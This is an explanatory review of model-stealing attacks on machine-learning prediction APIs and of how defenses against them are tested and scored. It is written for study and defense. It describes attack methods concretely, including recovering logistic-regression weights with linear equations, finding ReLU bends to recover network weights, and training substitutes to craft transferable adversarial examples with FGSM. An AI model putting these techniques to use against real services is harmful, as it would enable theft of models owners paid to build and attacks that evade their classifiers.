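# Threat models and success metrics for evaluating defenses against model stealing

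## How a defense against model stealing is tested

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs, recording its outputs, and training a second model on the pairs. The attacker never sees the original model's parameters or training data. Anyone who sells predictions over the internet runs this risk, because attackers use the same interface as paying customers. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, and how well any of them appears to work depends to a surprising degree on how its authors set up the test.

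A company might offer customers a classifier that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. Customers use it through a prediction API, an interface that accepts an image and returns an answer. The answer may be a hard label, which is only the predicted class ("beagle"), or a soft label, which is the full list of class probabilities (beagle 0.9, basset hound 0.1, boxer 0). The company's model is called the victim, and the attacker's copy is called the substitute. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists eleven other terms for the substitute, including surrogate, clone, student and knockoff.

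### The attack on prediction services

Most work on model stealing follows *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that sold predictions, and then attacked those models through the public interface. They considered several kinds of attacker: one who wants to stop paying per query, one who wants the private training data, and one who wants to study a copy of a spam or fraud filter to get past the real one.

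One simple attack recovers a model's secret parameters by solving linear equations. A logistic regression model with *d* input features returns the confidence *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)), where the weights **w** and the constant β are secret. This can be rearranged as log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + β, so each query gives the attacker one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns. The attacker can almost always solve for them with *d* + 1 random queries. Against an Amazon model that recognized handwritten digits, a multi-class version of this attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The copy matched the original model on every input tested.

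When a model returns only hard labels, an attacker cannot solve for its parameters directly from its outputs, because a label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input falls on. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still matched multi-class logistic models on more than 99.9% of inputs, but they needed 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with confidence scores.

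"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" includes a small evaluation of rounding as a defense. It repeats the attack with probabilities rounded to fewer decimals and plots the result beside the unrounded attack and an attack that uses only labels. On multi-class logistic models, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference (BigML already rounded to five). Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, which still did far better than the label-only attack. Rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack on most of the classification trees, but rounding had no effect on regression trees. How well rounding works as a defense therefore depends on the victim model and on whether the result is compared with the unrounded attack or the label-only one.

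### The evaluation loop

Attackers targeting a deep network like the dog classifier usually train a substitute that behaves similarly, rather than trying to recover the exact parameters. To evaluate a defense, the researcher has to simulate that whole process, acting as both attacker and defender.

Testing a defense begins with the inputs available to the attacker. If the victim model classifies dog breeds, the attacker might have real dog photos, photos of something else, or only a program that generates images. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who queries such a classifier with pictures of cats. Attackers with limited data can still succeed, and the paper cites attacks in which their substitute models reached up to 0.99 times the victim's accuracy.

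The attacker sends each input to the victim and stores the answer. The stored answers are the victim's own outputs in the clean run and outputs altered by the defense in the defended run. The attacker then trains the substitute until its outputs on the stored inputs resemble the stored answers, and the researcher scores it on test images not used in the attack. The usual scores are accuracy (how often the substitute predicts the true breed) and agreement (how often it gives the same label as the victim, right or wrong).

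The effect of the defense is the difference in the substitute's score between the two runs. Suppose the substitute scores 80% after training on clean outputs and 55% after training on defended ones. The 25-point drop can be attributed to the defense only if both runs used the same inputs, number of queries, substitute architecture and training recipe.

A test also has to separate the defense's effect from chance variation between runs. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran each attack with three random seeds on graph neural networks, which classify linked items. On a network of computer products, the copy made by one attack with a small query budget agreed with the victim on 67.9% of test items on average, with a standard deviation of 45.4 points. With that much variation, a single undefended run and a single defended run could differ by tens of points even if the defense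 had no effect.

A test must also measure the harm to honest customers, because a service that returned random breeds would be safe from theft but useless. *DivQAT* (2025), a defense for image classifiers that run at reduced numerical precision, uses the usual measures. It evaluates the thief's copy by its error rate and its rate of disagreement with the victim. It evaluates the damage to customers by the victim's own error rate and the ℓ1 distance between clean and defended probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. If the defense turns (0.9, 0.1, 0) into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The top answer is still "beagle", so the error rate does not change, but a customer who relied on the 0.9 now sees 0.5. *DivQAT* treats distances above 1 as large enough to hurt users who need precise probabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction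 Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off between protection and usefulness as critical for existing defenses.

### The families of defense and their idea of success

Success metrics vary between defenses. Many defenses change the model's outputs by rounding them, adding noise, or using more sophisticated methods. Prediction Poisoning, for instance, blends the true probabilities with a second distribution that pushes the training of the attacker's substitute model in a wrong direction. These defenses succeed if the substitute performs poorly and the outputs remain acceptable to customers.

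Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, Adaptive Misinformation, gives misleading answers only to unusual inputs. It checks the victim's highest class probability. A low value suggests that the input is unlike the victim's training data (out-of-distribution), so the service shifts to the answers of a second network that the owner has trained to be wrong. They define success as minimizing the substitute's accuracy on the victim's task while keeping the victim's accuracy on ordinary inputs above a threshold. They report that the defense lowers the substitute's accuracy by up to 40% and the victim's by less than 0.5%.

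Other defenses look for suspicious queries. One called PRADA examines the distances between a user's queries and raises an alarm when they deviate from a normal distribution. Detectors are usually scored on how well they separate attack queries from legitimate ones. *FlowGuard* (2026) pools 200 of each and reports the share of attack queries caught, the false alarm rate, and several related metrics. These metrics don't measure the quality of the substitute model, so a detector can score well even if the queries it missed are enough to train a decent copy. The even split also inflates precision. A detector that catches 95% of attack queries and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones has a precision of 95% when the two are equally common. If only one query in a thousand is an attack, the same detector's precision is just under 2%.

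Another approach is to make querying the model require more computation. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a scheme by Dziedzic and co-workers in which a user must solve a computational puzzle before getting an answer, and the puzzle is harder when the query would reveal more. The attacker's substitute model may be just as good as it would be without the defense, so the measure of success is how much the attacker's computation increases compared with an honest customer's.

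Watermarks are meant to prove theft after it happens. A scheme called DAWN changes the answers to a small number of queries, so that a substitute trained on them learns the changed answers and the owner can test for them. The test has to run on the stolen copy. *DeepTracer* (2025) does this, and also tries to destroy the mark by storing the copy at lower precision. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a 4-bit copy kept 70.35% accuracy and the mark showed up 99.40% of the time. At 3 bits the mark fell to 37.55%, but accuracy fell to 11.99%, barely better than guessing, which left the copy nearly useless. Other watermarks are easier to lose. When Zhao and colleagues ran each attack in *GraphIP-Bench* against each defended victim, several marks that the owner could verify reliably on the victim lost most of their signal in the substitute.

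Low agreement between the copy and the original model would be the wrong test for a watermark, and a faithful copy is weak evidence against a defense meant only to make stealing take more effort. Even among defenses of the same type, success is a matter of degree. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that making the copy too poor to be useful is often enough.

### The choices that fix the result

Six choices largely determine the result of a test: the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the defense, what data they have, how many queries they can make, how the researcher scores the outcome, and what result the researcher compares that score with. Suppose the dog company installs Adaptive Misinformation, and the defense stays the same while the test changes.

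If the attacker has plenty of real dog photos, the defense has little to act on, because those queries look ordinary. Kariyappa and Qureshi rule this attacker out by assumption. An attacker who suspects a defense may throw away answers that look wrong, while an unsuspecting one trains on every answer. The query budget also matters, and published attacks use anywhere from under 100 queries to over a million.

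How good a copy must be depends on what the attacker wants. A rival breed-naming service needs correct breeds. An attacker who wants to craft images that fool the victim may need much less. Tramèr and colleagues mention concurrent work by Papernot and co-workers in which substitutes that matched the victim only about 80% of the time were good enough for this. The same copy can also score differently on different test inputs. One of Tramèr and colleagues' copied decision trees, a spam filter, matched its victim on 100% of inputs drawn uniformly at random and on 87.20% of realistic ones.

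The comparison point is the easiest of the six to overlook. On a set of flower photographs, Kariyappa and Qureshi report a substitute accuracy of 14.3% under their defense and 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, with the victim's accuracy at about 91% in both cases. This is a large improvement over another defense, but measuring how much either one takes away from the attacker requires a comparison with a substitute copied from an undefended victim, or with whatever the attacker could have built without sending any queries.

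### An audit of 47 attack papers

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed the attack literature to see how often researchers state these choices. They collected 97 papers on stealing a model's behavior and examined the largest group, the 47 that attack image classifiers. For each paper, they recorded the attacker's data, the outputs the victim returned, whether the substitute and victim shared an architecture, the largest number of queries, and which scores the paper reported.

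The auditors had to reconstruct most of the test conditions from the experiments in the 47 papers. Only "a minor fraction" of the papers (the audit gives no count) explicitly defined a threat model, meaning an account of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Some papers defined one but ran no experiments that followed it. No single score appears in all 47 papers. Twenty-nine do not mention whether the substitute model was trained from scratch or started from a network already trained on other images, which can be a considerable head start.

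Some entries required a judgment call. The audit counts the half of a dataset that the victim's owner did not use as the victim's data if an attacker trains on it. It also counts an attack as "data-free" when the attacker trains an image generator on real photos and then queries with generated ones, even though the attacker has real photos. The audit acknowledges that there are reasonable arguments for ruling otherwise.

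One framework for comparing attacks sorts them into 24 scenarios by what the attacker knows. The attacker's data can come from the victim's original distribution, cover the same subject, be unrelated, or include no real data at all. The victim model's output can be hard labels, probabilities, or explanations or gradients, and the attacker's model can have the same architecture as the victim's or a different one. The framework leaves out the attacker's goals and query budget because researchers can report more scores or query counts without redesigning the attack, while a change in the attacker's knowledge can change the method.

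Oliynyk and colleagues hold that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same scenario, and by that rule very little of the field is comparable. The most common scenario (unrelated data, hard labels, different architectures) includes at most 11 of the 47 papers, two of them only because the architecture was unclear. A quarter of the scenarios have no papers, and more than half have three or fewer. These counts probably understate the problem, since the scenarios leave out earlier training, which too few papers report. The rule is arguably stricter than necessary, though. If an attack with no real data beats one that had data from the victim's own distribution, on the same victim and test set, it is safe to conclude that the first attack is better, because it had the disadvantage.

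The audit coded attack papers, not defenses, but defense researchers usually test against published attacks, each with its own assumptions about data, outputs and budget. *DeepTracer* mainly tests against three well-known attacks, which the audit files under three different kinds of data: the original distribution, unrelated images, and no real data. Each of the three results therefore applies to a different kind of attacker, and the results of two defense papers that chose different attacks have no common scale.

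The audit also found that attack papers tend to assume an attacker who knows little, which makes a successful attack more impressive. A defense should be tested against an attacker who knows a lot, so Oliynyk and colleagues recommend more work on well-informed attackers. The bias in published attacks can also affect how a defense is designed. Kariyappa and Qureshi observed that all existing attacks sent out-of-distribution queries and built a defense on that pattern, which describes attacks published by 2019 but may not hold for later ones. Researchers already have guidelines for testing defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, and tests against adaptive attackers are standard in that field. The audit calls for equivalent guidelines for model stealing.

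## Matching the right answers and matching the victim's answers

Suppose the dog-breed classifier mistakes harriers for beagles. A rival who wants to sell a competing service would rather have a copy that recognizes harriers, while an attacker looking for photographs the classifier gets wrong needs a copy that makes the same mistake. Both attackers query the same model and train on the same kind of answers, but they judge the copy by different standards, and a defense can hinder one while doing little against the other.

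### Theft and reconnaissance

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) turned this difference into a taxonomy that later papers such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still use. An attacker motivated by theft wants to stop paying for the service or to sell a similar one. An attacker motivated by reconnaissance wants to use the copy to prepare further attacks. This attacker can use the copy's weights to design adversarial examples in private before sending them to the victim, or to attempt membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data.

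A thief wants to maximize the copy's accuracy, which is the probability that it gives the true label to an input drawn from the task's distribution. Jagielski and colleagues consider this the easiest goal, because the copy doesn't have to reproduce the victim's mistakes and may even be more accurate than the victim.

A reconnaissance attacker wants fidelity, meaning a copy whose outputs are as likely as possible to be similar to the victim's on inputs from a chosen distribution. The definition doesn't specify the distribution or the measure of similarity. Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as similar when their top labels match, so their score is the same as agreement. The right distribution depends on the attack the copy will be used to prepare. An attacker planning membership inference needs fidelity on ordinary data, including outliers, while one planning to craft adversarial examples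 needs it on slightly altered inputs.

Functional equivalence is the strictest form of fidelity. It requires the copy to give the same output as the victim on every possible input, including images of static that no customer would send. Such a copy has perfect fidelity whatever inputs and similarity measure the researcher picks. It would also let the attacker study the network's internal representations, which sometimes reveal attributes of an input that are unrelated to the task.

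Even a functionally equivalent copy may not have the victim's exact weights. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving all the weights leading out of it does not change the network's answers, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them.

A drawing in a blog post by Jagielski and Papernot (2020), *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*, illustrates the goals. The victim is a straight line that separates red crosses from blue dots but puts four points on the wrong side. A second line, at a slightly different angle, classifies every point as the victim does, including those four. It has high fidelity, but it isn't functionally equivalent because a new point could land between the two lines. A third line classifies every point correctly, so it is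 the most accurate but disagrees with the victim on four points. A thief would prefer the third line, while an attacker doing reconnaissance would prefer the second.

### What training on queries cannot reach

The usual attack trains a substitute on the victim's answers. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this cannot produce a functionally equivalent copy, because training involves chance. The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, and arithmetic on a graphics processor varies slightly from run to run. Some of the substitute's answers therefore depend on chance in its training, as some of the victim's answers do on chance in its own.

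To see how much this matters, they gave the attacker every advantage. They labelled data by querying a victim trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten classes. They then trained models on the labelled data, ten times for each setting of the random seeds, and measured how often the models agreed. When the initial weights and order of examples differed, agreement on ordinary test images was 93.4%. Matching both to the victim's, so that only the processor's arithmetic varied, raised agreement to only 93.7%. The models were about 90% accurate.

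Agreement was much lower on inputs other than ordinary images. On adversarial examples made from the test set, it was 67.1% with neither seed fixed and 73.6% with both fixed. On images of uniformly random pixels, it was 60.2% and 65.7%, respectively.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set cannot get past about 93.4% agreement with the victim, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* repeats that figure as the maximum reached. The figure is specific to this task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues' own trained copy agreed with its victim on 97.61% of test images after 4,000 queries. On other tasks, too, retraining leaves some answers to chance, and a test on ordinary images understates how many.

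They also show that, in the worst case, a network with a single hidden layer of 3*k* units can output zero everywhere except on a fraction *p*^−*k* of its inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. An attacker may need on the order of *p*^*k* queries to find the exception. With 8-bit pixels *p* is 256, so finding the exception in a network with 12 hidden units could take about 4 billion queries. A related result covers learning methods that see the data only through noisy averages, as the standard training algorithms do. To copy a deep network with random weights, these methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Real victim models aren't random or built to hide things, so neither result shows that a particular commercial model is safe.

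Another of their theorems, which matters more for evaluation, is that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights available. This means that nobody knows an efficient method for it. In practice, researchers test agreement on a finite set of inputs. If a copy matches the victim on all of 10,000 independent test images, the true rate of disagreement on images of that kind could still be around 0.03%, and the test doesn't measure disagreement on other kinds.

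Attackers can get much closer to equivalence if they don't rely on training. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Along a straight line through input space, such a network's output is made of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The attack finds the bends and compares the slopes on either side, which gives the weights leading into that unit up to a scale and a sign. More queries determine the sign, and ordinary least squares then gives the output layer. On a handwritten-digit network with 12,500 parameters, the copies matched the victim on all 10,000 test images after roughly 150,000 queries. With a training step to repair numerical errors, the attack reached 99.31% agreement on a network of 400,000 parameters, using almost 5 million queries.

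This attack is also fragile because it requires the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, at 64-bit precision. Jagielski and colleagues report that it fails if the service perturbs the probabilities, withholds some of them or returns only labels. A service could therefore defeat the most ambitious form of model stealing with a defense that barely hinders a thief with a less ambitious goal. This is the practical reason Jagielski and Papernot advise defenders to first identify the type of extraction they want to prevent.

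### Accuracy, agreement and joint accuracy

Let *f* be the victim and *f̂* the substitute, and take *N* test inputs *x*ᵢ with true labels *y*ᵢ. **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*f̂*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

Agreement = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*f̂*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Joint accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *f̂*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) introduced joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models label correctly. Subtracting joint accuracy from agreement gives the share of inputs on which both models give the same wrong label, which can be used to examine how much of the agreement comes from copied mistakes.

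In their experiments, the copy reproduced few of the victim's mistakes. One victim was a ResNet-34 (a common image network) trained on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 93.61%. The attacker used the same architecture, started from a network already trained on other images, and bought 45,000 labels. The copy was 96.67% accurate, about three points better than the victim, and agreed with the victim on 93.50% of the test images. Both were right on 92.15% of the images (the joint accuracy), so the copy matched 92.15/93.61, or 98.44%, of the victim's right answers. The victim was wrong on 6.39% of the images, and the copy gave the same wrong label on 93.50 − 92.15 = 1.35%, or 21.13% of the victim's mistakes.

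This is a complete success for a thief, but a reconnaissance attacker who wanted to know where the victim fails would discover about a fifth of its mistakes. The share was higher for two other victims, at 43.57% and 51.40%. In both cases, victim and copy had the same kind of training history (both trained from scratch, or both started from a pretrained network), which Oliynyk and colleagues speculate is the reason for the higher share.

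They also conclude that a victim's accuracy limits how closely a substitute can agree with it. This makes sense as a tendency, since a more accurate victim makes fewer mistakes, which are hard for a copy to learn, but it isn't a strict limit. One of their copies agreed with a victim on 91.95% of images when the victim was 91.76% accurate, and Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers agreed on 93% at an accuracy of about 90%.

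The strict limits come from arithmetic. Let *a* be the victim's accuracy and *b* the substitute's, both measured on the same test set. The victim is wrong on a share 1 − *a* and the substitute on 1 − *b*. Even if they never make a mistake on the same input, both are right on the remaining *a* + *b* − 1, and there they must agree. If one model is more accurate than the other, then on at least |*a* − *b*| of the inputs one is right while the other is wrong, and there they must disagree. So

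max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

If the victim and substitute are both 90% accurate, their agreement can be anything from 80% to 100%. If both are 99% accurate, the range is only 98% to 100%, so on easy tasks the choice between measuring accuracy and measuring agreement hardly matters.

The scores also tend to stay close when there is no defense. Jagielski and colleagues report both scores for 12 sets of attack conditions on SVHN and CIFAR-10, with copies ranging from 53% to 97% accurate, and the two scores always differ by less than one percentage point. With a defense, one score may not be a reliable substitute for the other, because the defense deliberately interferes with what the copy learns and need not affect right answers and mistakes equally.

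### Two defenses that agreement cannot tell apart

The following numbers are invented. A victim is 90% accurate, and a researcher tests two defenses, A and B, against the same attack. The researcher measures the first two columns of figures and calculates the last two from them.

| | Copy's accuracy | Agreement | Joint accuracy | Victim's mistakes that the copy repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88% | 92% | 85–88% | 40–70% |
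| Defense A | 86% | 79% | 77.5–79% | 0–15% |
| Defense B | 70% | 78% | 69–70% | 80–90% |

The defenses are almost equally good at reducing the stolen model's agreement with the victim: A lowers it by 13 points and B by 14. But A lowers the stolen model's accuracy by only two points, while B lowers it by 18. B is the better choice for a company worried about a rival service, because A leaves the rival with a product nearly as good as before.

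The ranges for joint accuracy come from the same kind of reasoning as the bounds. Under defense A, both models are wrong on *J* − 0.76 of the inputs, where *J* is joint accuracy. Agreement is 0.79 and can exceed *J* by at most that amount, so 0.79 ≤ 2*J* − 0.76, and *J* is at least 0.775. *J* can't exceed agreement, so it is at most 0.79. The two models therefore give the same wrong answer on at most 1.5% of the inputs, out of the 10% on which the victim is wrong.

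The last column ranks the defenses in the opposite order. The model stolen under defense B is a poor classifier but repeats nearly all of the victim's mistakes, while the one stolen under defense A is a good classifier that makes its own mistakes. An attacker looking for the victim's errors would therefore do much better against B. Agreement doesn't show this difference because it adds shared right answers to shared mistakes, and B's fewer shared right answers are almost offset by its additional shared mistakes.

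Copies like the one under defense A exist. The pretrained ResNet-34 copy gave the right answer on about 71% of the images its victim got wrong. A copy that repeats 80–90% of its victim's mistakes would be unusual, judging by the 21–51% that Oliynyk and colleagues measured, though none of their victims had a defense. It might happen if most of the mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as labeling every harrier a beagle.

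### Agreement with which output?

A defended victim computes a clean output and releases a defended one, so "agreement with the victim" in a paper could refer to either.

An early published defense shows how far apart they can be. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a defense called Reverse Sigmoid, which lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. It replaces each probability *y* with

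*ŷ* = α(*y* − β(*s*(γ*s*⁻¹(*y*)) − ½)),

where *s* is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−*z*), β sets the strength, γ sets the shape, and α rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, for example, the dog classifier's (0.9, 0.1, 0) becomes (0.56, 0.24, 0.20). The answer is still "beagle", but a substitute trained on these probabilities learns that the animal might well be a boxer.

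Lee and colleagues report both accuracy and agreement on six datasets, measuring agreement against the clean victim's answers. The attacker in these tests sends 19,200 queries and trains on the returned probabilities as if they were genuine.

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy, clean / defended | Defended victim's agreement with clean victim | Copy's agreement, no defense / defense | Copy's accuracy under defense |
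|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99% / 99% | 99% | 93% / 68% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% / 87% | 99% | 95% / 70% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% / 73% | 85% | 82% / 40% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 43% / 43% | 100% | 48% / 2% | 2% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 51% / 51% | 99% | 62% / 37% | 31% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 81% / 81% | 100% | 84% / 60% | 60% |

For the copies, the two scores never differ by more than six points, so either one would lead to the same judgment of this defense against this attacker. They diverge for the victim itself. On CIFAR-10 the defense lowers accuracy only from 75% to 73% but changes the label on 15% of the images, which a customer who saw only the accuracy figures wouldn't guess. Accuracy would have dropped much more if every change had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so some changes must correct a mistake or replace one wrong label with another.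 Lee and colleagues designed the defense to preserve the top label, and they explain that it tends to do so when one class dominates. When two classes are nearly tied, the perturbation can swap them.

This also affects how to read the copy's score. Suppose an attacker copied the defended CIFAR-10 service perfectly. The copy would score 100% when compared with the defended output, but 85% when compared with the clean victim. A paper using the clean reference would credit the defense with 15 points of protection, even though the attacker had reproduced everything the public can see.

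The right reference depends on what the attacker will do with the copy. Adversarial examples have to fool the service as deployed, so the defended output is the natural reference for them. An owner who wants to keep the original model's behavior private should compare the copy with the clean output. When a defense never changes the top label, label agreement is the same with either reference, and only a comparison of probabilities can differ.

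Some defenses have no separate clean output. *DivQAT* builds its protection into training by rewarding the low-precision model for producing probabilities that differ from those of the full-precision original, and it measures disagreement against the deployed model's labels. On CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary low-precision training, this method raises the victim's error from 15.52% to 20.03%. It raises the error of a copy made with Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries with publicly available images, from 20.40% to 23.52%, so the victim loses more accuracy than the copy. Because copies learn the victim's mistakes poorly, a victim that makes more mistakes could agree less with its copies even if the training did nothing else to hinder theft. Readers should therefore check the victim's own error before interpreting a rise in disagreement for this kind of defense.

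### Agreement on which inputs?

Every agreement score is an average over some set of inputs, so it depends on which inputs are used. Tramèr and colleagues recognized this early and tested each copy on both realistic and uniformly random inputs. Their copy of a spam filter would have looked flawless if they had reported only the results on random inputs.

Neural networks tend to show the opposite pattern. Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers agreed on 93% of ordinary images and around 60% of random ones. The lower number matters if the goal is functional equivalence, but not to a thief, since nobody will pay for labels on random images. Agreement on adversarial examples, which was between 65% and 74%, is a better measure of how well a copy reproduces the victim's decision boundaries, because these inputs are deliberately pushed toward or across those boundaries.

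Ordinary test data can also miss parts of a model. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, points out that a copied decision tree can score high on natural data while missing whole branches that no test input reaches. This is the argument for adding uniformly sampled inputs to the test data, even when the attacker will never use such inputs.

An attacker's own estimate of how often a copy agrees with the victim can be badly off in either direction. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a copy of a CIFAR-10 victim on 45,000 artificial images from an image generator. The copy agreed with the victim on 92.94% of held-out images from the same generator but only 77.28% of real CIFAR-10 test images. A copy trained on CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same classes, agreed with the victim on 77.88% of the attacker's held-out images and 89.64% of the real test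 images. A defense evaluation that used the attackers' held-out images would therefore rank the two copies in the wrong order.

An average can also hide differences between groups of inputs. Earlier research found that models with similar accuracy can differ in how fairly they treat groups of people. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) extends that concern to stolen models and examines whether a copy with high fidelity really behaves like its victim. A copy that agrees with a loan-approval model on 95% of applicants could disagree only on applicants from one small group, which would matter to a regulator or a researcher using the copy to study the original.

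### Labels or probabilities?

Label agreement treats "beagle, 99% sure" and "beagle, 40% sure" as identical answers. To compare full probability lists, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For lists *p* and *q* it is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ),

summed over the classes. It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as *q* gives low probability to classes that *p* considers likely. For the clean dog output (0.9, 0.1, 0) and its perturbed version (0.56, 0.24, 0.20), KL(*p*‖*q*) is about 0.34 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, although the top label matches perfectly. The order matters as well. With the lists exchanged, the divergence is infinite, because the clean output gives the boxer a probability of exactly zero. A paper that reports KL divergence should therefore state which model comes first and how it handles zeros.

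The two measures can give very different results for the same defense. Reverse Sigmoid left 99% of the labels unchanged on MNIST but moved the probabilities by an average of 3.27 nats. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues also tested an attacker who discarded the probabilities and trained only on the top labels. This attacker's copy reached 78% agreement with 19,200 queries, about what a copy trained on clean probabilities reached with 4,800. The defense therefore made this attacker use four times as many queries to reach about the same label agreement. The copy's probabilities still differed considerably from the victim's after 19,200 queries, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this could make the copy less useful for crafting adversarial examples.

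That may be true, but their paper doesn't test it. The case for comparing probabilities is clearer with membership inference, where the attacker looks at the model's confidence about a record as well as its label. Jagielski and colleagues say this attack works better when the copy reproduces the victim's confidence. If the concern is a rival selling breed names, a large KL divergence is weak evidence of protection, because the copy may still name the breeds correctly.

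### Choosing a score to fit the harm

Defining protection by the copy's accuracy assumes, explicitly or not, that the attacker's goal is theft. Kariyappa and Qureshi define it this way for Adaptive Misinformation. *D-ADD* (2025), an add-on to existing defenses, likewise measures protection by how far the copy's performance on the victim's task falls. The choice is reasonable for a company that sells predictions, because it loses money when a competitor can give customers right answers.

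Accuracy is a poor measure of success when an attacker steals a model to prepare further attacks. *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity* (2023) scores its attack by fidelity because a clone that agrees with the victim helps with later attacks, even if it isn't especially good at the task. For an attacker who wants adversarial examples, the share that also fool the victim is a more direct measure than agreement. In their audit of attack papers, Oliynyk and colleagues still advise researchers who measure only this share to report accuracy and agreement too, since the researchers' methods might also be good at ordinary theft.

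Unlike accuracy, agreement needs no true labels, as Oliynyk and colleagues noted in their earlier survey, because the victim's answers serve as the reference. A researcher can therefore measure it on unlabelled photographs or on random pixels, which have no correct breed. An attacker can also monitor it during the attack by making some extra queries.

The main weakness of fidelity is that a model can agree with the victim without copying it. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose owner had trained it on a billion Instagram photographs. They also trained a comparison model on the public labels of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images, without querying the victim. On a lenient measure of fidelity that considers each model's top five labels, the comparison model scored 95.11% and the copy trained with the victim's answers on the same images scored 96.24%, so almost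 all of the agreement came from two competent models recognizing the same objects.

A researcher who has the copy's predictions, the victim's predictions and the true labels can compute accuracy, agreement and joint accuracy in seconds. Yet of the 44 attack papers that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate in *Attackers Can Do Better*, 26 report only accuracy, six report only fidelity and 12 report both. Jagielski and colleagues could only partly compare their weight-recovery attack with an earlier one that measures a processor's electrical activity. The earlier paper had reported the copy's accuracy but not its fidelity, so they could compare how precisely each attack recovered the weights but not how closely each copy's predictions matched its victim's.

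One reasonable objection to reporting more scores is that authors get more chances to find one that makes their defense look good. In the invented example, the inventor of defense A could put the 13-point fall in agreement in the abstract and the two-point fall in accuracy in an appendix. Leaving out accuracy would make this easier. A better safeguard is to name the harm before running the test, choose the main score to match it, and report the other scores beside it, stating the reference output and the test inputs. Defense A's inventor would then have to say whether the defense is meant to stop a rival breed-naming service. If it is, the main result is the two-point fall in accuracy.

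## Adversarial examples that transfer from the copy to the victim

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies one as a stop sign and the other as a yield sign. An attacker who wants to get malware past a filter needs such inputs, and may want a copy of the filter only to build them.

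The usual methods for building them need the model's gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*, *y*)),

where *L* is the model's error on image *x* with label *y*. Every pixel moves up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the error. A customer of a prediction API can't compute the victim's gradient but can compute the gradient of a copy, and images that fool the copy often fool the victim too.

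Papernot and colleagues built an attack for this purpose. The attacker starts with a few images, queries the victim for their labels, and trains a substitute on them. The attacker then shifts each image in a direction to which the substitute is sensitive, queries the victim for labels on the shifted images, and trains again, so the collection doubles each round. The main aim is to trace the victim's decision boundaries with few queries, and the substitute's accuracy is secondary.

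"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" reports a test on a digit classifier that the researchers had trained through MetaMind, a company that offered machine learning online. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the researchers collected 6,400 labelled images and trained a copy that was 67.00% accurate. That copy would be too inaccurate to sell, but the victim misclassified 78.72% of the images altered with its gradients, at ε = 0.3. A second copy, which started from 150 standard test images, was 81.20% accurate and fooled the victim 84.24% of the time.

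### What counts as a transferred example

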